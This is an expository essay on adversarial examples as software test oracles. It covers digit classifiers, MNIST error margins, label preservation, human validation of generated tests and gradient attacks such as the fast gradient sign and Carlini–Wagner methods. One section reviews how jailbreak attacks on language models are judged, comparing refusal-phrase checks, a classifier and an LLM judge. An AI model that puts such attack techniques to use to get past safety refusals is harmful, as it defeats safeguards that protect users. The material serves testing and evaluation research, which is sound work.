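# Adversarial examples as a test oracle: what finding failures shows about a model, and what it cannot show about a test set

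## Test sets, failures and three different claims about a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone found by searching for a mistake in a machine-learning model. The search usually starts from an ordinary image that the model labels correctly and ends with a slightly altered copy that it labels wrongly. A person often could not tell the copy from the original. Researchers were building such inputs against spam filters by 2004, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name later, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for tiny changes that would make deep neural networks mislabel images, and found one for every image they tried.

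People now test models by searching for adversarial examples. Unlike most tests, a successful search produces a concrete failure that anyone can rerun. How much more it shows depends on what the tester wanted to know. "This model makes mistakes" might mean that a mistake exists somewhere, that one exists close to a particular image, or that mistakes are common in daily use. Good evidence for one of these claims can be very weak evidence for another.

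### A digit reader and its failure rate

A machine that reads handwritten postal codes makes a good test case, since the job is small enough to write down in full and researchers have documented the data unusually well. Its core is a *classifier*, a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. Here $x$ is an image of a single digit, 28 by 28 pixels, which amounts to 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is one of the ten digits. Write $c(x)$ for the correct label. The reader fails on $x$ when $f(x) \neq c(x)$. (Software testers call whatever supplies $c(x)$ the *test oracle*. For a scanned digit it is normally a person.)

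The reader will not receive all images equally often. Most lists of 784 numbers look like television static and will never appear on an envelope. Let $P$ be the *operational distribution*, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system receives in use. Software engineers call it the operational profile. According to Musa's *The Operational Profile* (1996), they developed the idea to make testing as realistic as possible and to have reliability figures reflect that realism.

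The *failure rate* $p$ is the probability that the model is wrong on an input from $P$. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, define it with an integral, which in the present notation reads

$$p = P\big(f(x)\neq c(x)\big) = \int \mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq c(x)]\,P(x)\,dx .$$

The bracket is 1 for an input that the model gets wrong and 0 for any other, and the density $P(x)$ weights each input by how likely it is to come up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gets 40% of crossed sevens wrong and 0.5% of everything else. Where crossed sevens make up 2% of the digits in the mail, $p = 0.02 \times 0.40 + 0.98 \times 0.005$, or about 1.3%. In a country where they make up 10%, $p$ is about 4.5%, even though $f$ is the same. The misread crossed sevens form a *failure region*, a set of inputs on which the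 model fails, and how much a failure region adds to $p$ depends on how often its inputs come up in ordinary use. So it makes little sense to give a model's failure rate without saying which distribution of inputs it applies to.

Nobody has $P$ written out, so testers estimate that integral. They draw $n$ inputs, attach the correct labels, and count the $k$ inputs the model gets wrong. The *test error* $k/n$ is their estimate of $p$. The usual test set for handwritten digits is MNIST's, which has 10,000 images. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, trained seven classifiers on MNIST's training images, and the best, a small convolutional network, had a test error of 0.83%.

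How far off might that be? The standard margin, which Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, spell out for this very test set, is

$$\frac{k}{n} \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{\frac{k}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)}{n}}$$

at 95% confidence. For 83 errors in 10,000 it gives 0.83% ± 0.18%, a range from 0.65% to 1.01%. That only just fails to support the statement "below 1%".

The margin covers only sampling error. It assumes that the test examples are independent draws from $P$ and that people use the test set once. MNIST fits neither assumption well. Hundreds of publications have reported results on the same 10,000 test images, and when Yadav and Bottou traced the images back to their writers, they found that 48 people had written nearly half of them. They also reconstructed 50,000 more test digits that MNIST's makers had prepared but never distributed. A small network of theirs had an error of 0.82%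 on the original 10,000 images and 1.08% on the other 50,000. The gap is modest, but the error on the original images was about a quarter lower.

### Seeds, budgets and the size of a change

An attack starts from a *seed*, a natural input $x$. An input is natural if it arose in ordinary use and nobody altered it or built it to make the model fail. The attack adds a perturbation $\delta$, which must be small, to get $x' = x + \delta$. The *perturbation budget* $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attack may make to the seed.

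"Largest" needs a measure of size, and there are three in common use. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them for images as follows:

- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that changed.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line length of the change: square each pixel's change, add up the squares, take the root.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

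An image of three pixels is enough to see how they differ. Take the seed $x = (0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.9)$ and three ways of altering it:

| Change $\delta$ | Altered image $x'$ | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −0.5) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.3, −0.4) | (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | (0.0, 0.3, 0.7) | 3 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

The top row is the smallest change in $L_0$ but the largest in $L_\infty$. A budget of $\varepsilon = 0.3$ in $L_\infty$ allows only the bottom row, and a budget of one pixel in $L_0$ allows only the top row, so a budget has to be stated with its norm. For a given $L_\infty$ budget, the largest possible $L_2$ length also grows with the number of pixels. On a 784-pixel digit, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in $L_\infty$ lets every pixel move a tenth of the way from black to white, and the $L_2$ length of the change can reach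 $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$.

*Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), distinguishes two ways that attacks use these norms. Some attacks fix a limit on the perturbation's size in advance and look for any error within it. Others minimise the size. Szegedy and colleagues used the second approach, looking for the smallest $\delta$, measured in $L_2$, that would give the image a wrong label of their choosing while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.

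In both cases the norm is a rough proxy for whether two inputs look the same to a person. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perception. The NIST glossary sets no size limit and counts as adversarial any "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in deployment.

### What someone might claim about the reader

Suppose a vendor offers the digit reader to a post office. The vendor and its critics could make at least four different claims about it.

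1. Some input fails. There is an image of a digit that the reader gets wrong.
2. No input in a stated region fails. For example, every image within $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in $L_\infty$ of this particular scanned 7 comes out as a 7.
3. The failure rate is below a stated number. On this office's mail, the reader gets fewer than one digit in a hundred wrong.
4. The test set resembles $P$. The digits in the vendor's test are like the digits on this office's mail.

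Only the first three are about the reader. Whether the test digits resemble those in the mail depends on the digits, and improving the reader would not change it.

One example is enough to show that a model fails on some input, without statistics or knowledge of $P$. Almost any real model fails on some input even before an attack. Wagstaff's best network, for example, misclassifies 83 images in its own test set. An attack shows where such failures are. Two of the digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked had test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%, respectable for simple networks of the time, yet each image they classified correctly had another very close to it that they misclassified.

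The claim that no input in a region fails needs a proof that covers all the inputs together, because there are too many to check one at a time. Even if each of the 784 pixels can only stay the same or change by one grey level, the region contains $2^{784}$ images, roughly $10^{236}$.

Carlini and Wagner describe attacks and proofs as bounding the same unknown, the distance from the seed to the nearest error, from opposite sides. An attack that finds an error at distance 0.3 shows that the nearest error is no farther away than that. A proof that covers every image within a distance of 0.1, called the *certified radius*, shows that the nearest error is more than 0.1 away. Carlini and Wagner add that proofs are much harder to carry out. Even a successful proof may show only that the label stays constant, not that it is correct. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs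 "dogs" for every input, which is perfectly robust but useless.

To show that a model's failure rate is below a stated number, a tester needs a random sample from $P$, large enough that the estimated rate plus its margin of error is below that number. A single counterexample does not refute a claim of "fewer than one in a hundred", since the claim allows for failures. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction within a small region around one seed, separating whether any error exists from how likely an error is.

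The vendor also has to say what counts as one input. Wagstaff's network misreads 0.83% of single digits but 2.99% of whole five-digit US postal codes (ZIP Codes), because one wrong digit makes the whole code wrong and can send a letter to the wrong town. The error rate for codes also varied by place, from about 0% in Vermont to 8% around Los Angeles when codes were grouped by their first two digits. The average group had only about a hundred test codes, so some of that spread must be noise (an 8% error rate on a hundred codes has a margin of about five points either way). Still, a postmaster in Los Angeles has reason to ask for a local figure.

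The remaining question is whether the test set resembles the mail. Answering it requires evidence from outside the model about where the test digits came from, who wrote them, and what the mail is like. People often confuse the several meanings of "representative", but the history of these digits shows the basic difficulty whichever meaning is used.

NIST first collected training digits from Census Bureau employees and test digits from 500 high school students in Maryland. Wagstaff recounts that the students' digits were significantly harder to read in an early evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations. MNIST's makers then mixed the two groups so that the training and test data would match each other. Neither group was a sample of the people who address envelopes, and mixing them did not make either set more representative of handwriting on mail.

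Wagstaff's figures illustrate such a mismatch. If postal codes were made of digits like MNIST's and errors fell independently, a single-digit error of 0.83% would imply an error of $1 - (1 - 0.0083)^5$, about 4.1%, on five-digit codes. The network's actual error was 2.99%, so the MNIST figure was too pessimistic. Wagstaff saw the same kind of gap with another classifier and thinks the mix of digits likely contributes. The digits 0, 3, 4 and 5 are common in the postal codes, while 1, 2, 7 and 9 are the most common in the MNIST test set. The mix of writers probably matters too. Students wrote half of the MNIST test digits but, according to counts from Wagstaff and from Yadav and Bottou, were only about one in seven of the people who wrote the postal codes.

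Wagstaff's set is not a sample of real mail either. Wagstaff picked codes at random from the 37,988 in use, so a hamlet's code was as likely to be chosen as a Manhattan block's, and then assembled each code from isolated digits by a single writer. Real mail could well be harder to classify. An older collection of digits from the US Postal Service was a fair bit harder than MNIST, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes, and a non-negligible share of its digits look unrecognisable even to people.

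An image found by attacking the reader establishes that a failure exists, and if it lies inside a region claimed to be free of failures, it refutes that claim (provided that the altered image still shows the same digit). It does not give a failure rate, because the attack searched for errors instead of sampling at random from $P$. It also gives no information about where the vendor's test digits came from. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might have "extremely low probability" and yet lie close to virtually every test case, and they left the question of how often such inputs appear to future research.

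## How a small perturbation supplies the right answer

An attack on the digit reader has found an error only if the reader's answer for the altered image is wrong. Nobody has labelled that image, because the attack has just created it, perhaps after trying thousands of others. Having a person label every candidate would be impractical.

Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*, and they faced it long before anyone attacked neural networks. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) discusses programs written "in order to determine the answer in the first place", which leaves testers without right answers to check the output against. Testers of a digit reader have the same problem with every image outside its labelled data.

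The survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) compares a test oracle, which accepts or rejects a system's behaviour, with an imaginary oracle that is always right. A test oracle is *sound* if it accepts only correct behaviour, so an unsound one misses some real errors. It is *complete* if it accepts all correct behaviour, so an incomplete one reports some errors that aren't there.

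One way around the problem is a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that connects a correct program's outputs on different inputs. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes $e^x$. A tester may not know the value of $e^{0.3}$ but does know that $e^{0.3} \times e^{-0.3} = 1$, so they can run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and multiply the outputs. If the product differs from 1 by more than rounding error, at least one output is wrong. If it is 1, the tester has learned little, because a program that always returns 1 would also pass. The rule need not be arithmetic. For example, a search engine should find at least as many pages for "cats or dogs" as for "cats".

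### Small change, same label

Adversarial testing uses a metamorphic relation too. It assumes that a small enough change to an image leaves the correct label alone:

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; c(x+\delta) = c(x).$$

This assumption is called *label preservation*. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) states it more generally, for any alteration with adjustable settings and any yes-or-no check on those settings that guarantees the label stays the same. For pixel changes, the settings are $\delta$, and the check is whether $\delta$ is within the budget.

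Where the assumption holds, a perfect reader gives $x$ and $x+\delta$ the same answer. If a real reader gives them different answers, at least one must be wrong, just as with the exponentials. We can tell which by comparing both answers with the seed's recorded label $y$. If $f(x) = y$ and $f(x+\delta) \neq y$, the reader got the altered image wrong. A computer can check this without a person looking at either image.

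The argument has three premises:

1. The seed's recorded label is correct, so $y = c(x)$.
2. The altered image still shows a digit.
3. That digit is the same as the seed's.

Suppose an attack changes an image of a 7 so that it actually shows a 1, but the oracle's expected answer is still "7". If the model answers "1", the oracle reports an error although the answer is right, so the oracle is incomplete. It is also unsound, because it would accept the wrong answer "7". Someone may notice the false alarm because it appears on the list of failures, but the accepted error does not appear there.

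For MNIST, the little evidence on the seeds' own labels is reassuring. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, had people label 100 unaltered test digits. Everyone agreed on 98 of them, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. The digit they agreed on always matched the recorded label. Still, finding no wrong labels in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true mislabeling rate of up to about 3%, well above the 0.83% test error of Wagstaff's best network.

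### A 3 that becomes a 5 within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues mainly looked for failures of label preservation, small changes that would make people change their answer but, they hoped, would not change the models' answers. For each seed, their program took images of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly, and picked the one closest to the seed. It then copied over only some patches of the difference between the two images, to limit the number of altered pixels. In one case it turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels.

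Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new label. By that standard, the label changed for 55 of the 100 images made by altering few pixels, and the median change among those 55 was 25 pixels out of 784. The share was 21% under an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and 37% under a budget of 0.4. One of the researchers then edited digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget, and changed the label of 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4, so the program had missed most of the available changes at the larger budget.

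The 88% is less surprising given how much the attack can change each pixel. At a budget of 0.5 it could turn any digit into a blank grey square, because every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey. At 0.4 it can darken a white stroke to 0.6 and lighten the black background to 0.4, which leaves little contrast between them.

Even a model with a correct proof of robustness can give perturbed images labels that people disagree with. The designers of one network correctly proved that, for 87% of the test digits, it returns the recorded label for every image within 0.4 of the seed. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the network on their 100 automatically made images at that limit, it gave the seed's label 96% of the time. Its labels matched those given by people only about 60% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the hand-edited images.

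False labels can also get into a model through *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to give each altered image its seed's label. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on images whose alterations, within a budget of 0.3, had changed people's answers. An ordinary network matched people's new answers on 33% of these images, while a network adversarially trained with the same budget matched them on none. There were at most a few dozen such images, but every robust network did worse than the ordinary one.

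A better measure of distance could repair the oracle if it always placed two images of the same digit closer together than two images of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the recognition task, because anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled image. A tester with this measure could use it in place of the reader under test, so Weyuker's problem remains.

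An imperfect measure can still work if the budget is small enough, but someone has to choose the budget, usually by eye. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Dunn and colleagues give 3 as a typical limit in $L_2$. Tramèr and colleagues show changes of size 19 and 22 that replace a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry, so a limit of 3 looks fairly safe, though smaller changes than theirs might do the same. The typical $L_\infty$ limit of 16/255 looks less safe. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of that size that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and "shower curtain" is an ImageNet category.

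### What people saw in generated tests

An altered image may also show no digit at all, and the reader will still return one of its ten labels. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input *valid* if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is not a valid input for a classifier of animals, which will nevertheless name an animal. (Some evolutionary attacks go further and produce images that look like nothing to a person.)

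Riccio and Tonella had people check the output of five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, a method by Dunn and colleagues, alter numbers inside a neural network that draws images. DeepJanus alters the curves of a vector drawing. Each generator made 100 failing images from handwritten fives and 100 from fives in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Every generator except DeepJanus also made 20 from ImageNet pictures of pizza. Of the 220 people who took part, two labelled each image, and they could answer that it showed nothing of the right kind. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two disagreed. In the table, "kept" is the share of valid images that still had the seed's label.

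| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

On handwritten digits, DLFuzz, which adds slight noise, meets the premises almost perfectly. Sinvad's digits were just as recognisable, but 42% of them had become other digits. On house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their label, averaged over the five tools. Most of Sinvad's images looked like real house numbers, but hardly any were still fives. An automatic check for realism would not help much. The study's headline figure of 84% valid comes from two programs that check whether an image resembles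 the training data, and a convincing 3 does so even if it started out as a 5.

DLFuzz's 50% on house numbers is odd, given how little it changes each image. Riccio and Tonella point out that the pixel-based tools either had no limit on the total change or limited only each step, so small changes could add up. Alternatively, some of the seeds may already have been hard to read, since the photographs are small and often include neighbouring digits. The ImageNet figures rest on very few images, with Sinvad's 83% being five out of six.

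*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, by Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), describes a larger experiment with three kinds of image generator, including the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. The five classification tasks covered handwritten digits, house numbers, small pictures of animals and vehicles, ImageNet teddy bears, and ImageNet pizzas. A search started from up to 100 seeds per generator and task, and repeatedly mutated and recombined the generator's input numbers until the classifier changed its answer. Two people again judged each image, and 364 people took part in all.

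Across all runs, the search produced 1,819 apparent failures. Both assessors recognised something of the right kind in 1,177 of them (65%), and 634 of those still had the seed's label. So people confirmed about 35% of the apparent failures overall, with 64% confirmed for pizza and 14% for house numbers. These shares are not directly comparable with the earlier study's, because Maryam and colleagues kept images in the total even when the assessors disagreed about them.

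Maryam and colleagues ran every search with two starting step sizes, one ten times the other, and found no clear evidence that the larger step lost more labels. Pooled over all tasks, 55% of the valid images kept their label with the small step and 53% with the large one. The starting step did not cap the total change, though, since the search doubled its step whenever it got stuck.

A more likely reason for the lost labels is that the search stopped as soon as the classifier's prediction changed, and one of the easier ways to make a good classifier predict "3" is to draw a 3. An earlier human study by Riccio and Tonella fits this explanation. It found that failing images were more often invalid when the generator had worked against a good classifier than when it had worked against a poor one. So the better the model, the less a tester should trust a reported failure that no person has looked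 at.

In the newer experiment, two of the three generators produced their own seeds, so the "recorded" label was the class that the search had requested. The search then kept only the seeds that the classifier under test assigned to that class, so the oracle relied partly on the system under test to confirm its labels.

### Tests far from any seed

A small budget keeps the label correct because every test stays close to an image that someone has already labelled. Many ordinary variations lie much farther away. A handwritten 7 moved two pixels to the right is still a 7, but pixels along its edges go from black to white, an $L_\infty$ change of about 1. Adding a crossbar causes a change of similar size. If the vendor's test set contains no crossed sevens, an attack with a budget of 0.1 cannot make one, so it will never reach the failure region that crossed sevens form.

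Testers can add relations by hand for shifts, rotations, brightness or fog. Each relation depends on its own assumption that the change preserves the label, which can fail (a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9). Each also covers only a change that somebody thought of, so testers need new labels for anything else.

Dunn and colleagues tried to create tests farther from the seeds without collecting those labels. They used BigGAN, a network that generates an image by passing a class name and random numbers through 18 layers. The early layers tend to control large features such as an object's shape and position, while later ones deal more with texture and colour. The method adds small changes to the outputs of the first six layers and adjusts them step by step until the classifier confidently gives a chosen wrong label. A limit on the total size of these internal changes replaces the pixel budget.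 In a check on 1,000 seeds, every resulting test was farther from its seed than the usual pixel budgets allow.

To see whether such tests reveal anything new, Dunn and colleagues built faults into classifiers. They trained one classifier, for example, to tell palaces from castles by whether the sky was clear or cloudy. In 67% of the tests that changed its answer from palace to castle, and 73% of those that changed it from castle to palace, the sky had visibly changed in the expected direction. For a fault that depended on which side a mug's handle was on, the shares were only 15% and 16%. Dunn's team judged the pictures themselves and concede that this was partly subjective. But a change too small to see cannot add clouds, so a pixel attack would not have exposed the palace fault.

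Dunn and colleagues also tested a strong existing classifier, EfficientNet-B4. To check whether pixel attacks would have exposed the same weaknesses, they gave both kinds of test to two networks adversarially trained against pixel changes. Those networks got 56% and 53% of the pixel tests right, but only 27% and 24% of the new tests. The researchers conclude that the new tests find different faults from those found by pixel attacks.

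That conclusion depends on the labels. In earlier experiments by the same group, people judged that about 80% of such tests kept their label. If the other 20% did change class, the trained networks may have classified some of them correctly and been marked wrong. Even on the most generous assumption, the 27% rises only to 27/80, or 34%, still far below 56%. The same comparison gives much weaker evidence on tests built against an older classifier, ResNet50. The better of the two networks scored 36% on pixel tests and 25% on the new ones, and the correction could raise the 25% to 31%.

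The 80% does not hold for other data, either. When Riccio and Tonella tried the method, all 20 pizzas kept their label, but only about half of the valid digits did. Anyone who applies the method to a new task has to ask people again whether the labels still hold, and so does some of the labelling work that the method was meant to avoid.

### When the oracle is a judge

With language models, the oracle is often a *judge*, a procedure for deciding whether the model's response is a failure. In safety tests, a failure is usually harmful help that the model should have refused to give. Many different texts could count as such help, so the judge has no single recorded answer to compare the response with.

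Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared three judges on the results of eight attacks against three language models, with 50 harmful requests each. One judge counts an attack as successful if the response contains no stock refusal phrases. Another is a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, instructed to score whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. On average across all attacks and models, the phrase check counted 68.3% of the requests as successes, the classifier 20.0% and Qwen3 26.8%.

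The gaps were wider for individual attacks. On one attack, the phrase check counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), the classifier counted 94, and Qwen3 counted 4 (2.7%). Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 of the responses to that attack and found that the model had neither refused nor answered the request in 31 of them. The judges differ in more than strictness, since on another attack the classifier counted no successes while Qwen3 counted 56 in 150.

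Nguyen and colleagues write that all three judges worked from the same set of generated responses, but they did not fully document which responses each judge scored when an attack produced several. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how the procedures selected responses. They also did not check the judges against independent human labels, so readers cannot tell from the rates which judge is right. The closest they came to a human check was in a separate experiment. They sent one model the 50 unaltered requests 100 times each and counted a request as a success if the judging procedure found a harmful answer among the 100 responses. The success rate was 100% with the phrase check, 80% with the classifier, 50% with Qwen3, and about 42% in an informal reading by one of the researchers.

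## Gradient attacks: what they compute and what a failed attack shows

A label check or a judge can only assess inputs that someone has already found. For image classifiers, testers usually find these inputs using the network's derivatives, which works well mostly for arithmetic reasons.

### Why following the gradient beats adding noise

A classifier much simpler than the digit reader multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results, and chooses between two labels by whether the total is above zero. In this example, each input is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all, and every weight is +1 or −1.

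An attacker may move each input by 0.01. If they raise the inputs with positive weights and lower the others, every change adds to the total, which rises by $0.01 \times 3{,}072 = 30.7$. If they choose each direction by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is $0.01 \times \sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 0.55. The two changes are equally large in $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Trying more random patterns doesn't help much, since fewer than one in fifty million would raise the total by even a tenth of 30.7.

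*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that with $n$ inputs, weights of average size $m$ and an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the worst change shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$.

A neural network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given image it behaves roughly like one, and the *gradient* supplies the weights. The gradient lists how fast some score changes as each input increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass. The usual score is the *cross-entropy loss* $L(x, y)$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label $y$. To push an image away from its correct label, Goodfellow and colleagues take one step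 that raises this loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it raised the error of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deep network to 89.4%. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and they note that people can still read the altered digits without difficulty. Two versions of the deep network trained on randomly disturbed images still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the attack's images wrong, while training on the attack's images reduced the error to 17.9%. That fits the arithmetic, because random noise hardly ever points in the harmful direction.

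Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Taken literally, this seems wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign copy passes through many different linear pieces of the network, and tends to pass through more of them than a line in a random direction. But an attack can succeed across many linear pieces as long as the score keeps rising. Carlini and Wagner measured the score of the target label along the line from a seed to an adversarial example, for 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten categories). They found that the score followed a nearly straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. They used a different attack on different networks, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

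### The first search for the nearest error

Szegedy and colleagues had started from a harder question than how to raise the loss. In symbols, with $t$ for the wrong label they chose, their search for the smallest change is

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)=t,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

The requirement $f(x+\delta)=t$ is awkward for a gradient method. A label jumps from "7" to "1" with nothing in between, so there is no slope to follow. They therefore replaced the label with the loss for the target, which does have a slope:

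$$\text{minimise } c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta,\,t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

The constant $c$ (unrelated to the correct label $c(x)$) sets how strongly the search penalises distance from the seed. If $c$ is too large, the search stays at the seed and fails, and if it is too small, the search succeeds but ends farther from the seed than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues searched over values of $c$ to get a close adversarial example, and solved the problem for each value with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves.

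The method returns a misclassified image close to the seed, but not necessarily the closest one, because a neural network's loss has many local minima. If the loss were convex, the method would find the closest one.

Szegedy and colleagues tested a digit network, FC100-100-10, which has two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs and made no errors on its training images. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for a 784-pixel digit is the $L_2$ length divided by 28. Adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 were enough to make the network misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 raised the error rate to 5%. A tester who tried only noise of 0.1 would have correctly concluded that the network tolerates it, but would have missed the adversarial failures near these images.

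They then fed the altered images to other networks. A larger network misclassified 6.6% of the images made to fool FC100-100-10, and FC100-100-10 misclassified 20.3% of those made to fool the larger network. To see whether this depended on shared training data, they split MNIST's 60,000 training images in half and trained networks on each half. A network trained on the second half misclassified 5.9% of the test images altered to fool a network of the same design trained on the first half, compared with 2.4% of test images with noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while noise of that size gave only 2.7%.

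The low figures for the shortest changes are expected, because a minimal change stops just past the first network's boundary, and another network's boundary will usually be a little farther off. The 43% is more informative because it means that many of these errors are not specific to one training run. It also means that testers can attack a model they can't inspect by attacking a stand-in and using the resulting images on the model.

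### Carlini and Wagner's attack, step by step

Carlini and Wagner kept the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed and rebuilt most of the method. Their main attack minimises $L_2$ distance.

It begins with the network's raw scores. A classifier computes one score per label, called a *logit* and written $Z_i$, and turns the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function, $e^{Z_i}/\sum_j e^{Z_j}$. The label with the largest logit wins. The attack works on the margin between logits:

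$$g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Suppose the image shows a 7, the target is "1", and the logits are 9 for "7", 6 for "1" and less for everything else. With $\kappa = 0$, $g$ is 3, the difference between the highest other logit and the target's. It falls to 0 when the two are equal and goes no lower, so the attack can then improve only by making the change smaller. A positive $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least $\kappa$.

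The next step deals with the limits on pixel values. Clipping pixels back into the range from 0 to 1 disturbs optimisers that build up momentum. Putting the clipping inside the objective has a different drawback, since a pixel can drift past the limit to where the objective is flat and get stuck there. Carlini and Wagner avoid both by writing each altered pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)$ and searching over $w$. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, every $w$ gives a legal pixel. The attack then solves

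$$\text{minimise over } w:\quad \big\|\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)-x\big\|_2^2 + c\cdot g\big(\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)\big).$$

Here $c$ multiplies the margin, so a large $c$ makes success matter more than distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest $c$ that works is usually a good choice. They look for it by binary search, lowering $c$ after a success and raising it after a failure. Their experiments on the method used 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 gradient steps.

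Gradient descent can still settle in a poor local minimum, so the attack restarts from several random points near the seed, no farther from it than the closest adversarial example so far. Finally, it rounds every pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. If the rounded image is no longer adversarial, the attack searches further by adjusting one pixel at a time.

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin after comparing seven objectives on 1,000 random instances. The table gives their MNIST results with the $\tanh$ variable. Distances are averages over successful attacks only.

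| Objective | Random target: success | Random target: mean $L_2$ | Hardest target: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| The same, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 | 17% |
| Shortfall of target's probability from one half | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| Logarithm of target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
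| The same, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

(These distances are about twice those they report for the finished attack, so the ranking matters more than the numbers.)

The probability margin has the smallest mean distance only because the average leaves out the harder cases, where it failed. It fails because a confident network's probabilities barely change near the seed. For one objective with this problem, the average gradient was about one millionth at the seed and one half near the adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start the search is then far too large for the rest of it.

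Someone who tested this network with the probability margin alone would have reported that, for 82% of the images, an attack could not produce at least one of the wrong labels, even though attacks using the logit margin produced every wrong label for every image.

### A found error is a bound, a failed search is not

A found error puts an upper limit on $d(x)$, the distance from the seed to the nearest error. This limit holds however crude the attack was, as long as the oracle correctly marks the model's answer as wrong. A better attack lowers the limit for the same model. On the digit network, the earlier DeepFool attack found errors at an average distance of 2.11, and Carlini and Wagner's attack found them at 1.36.

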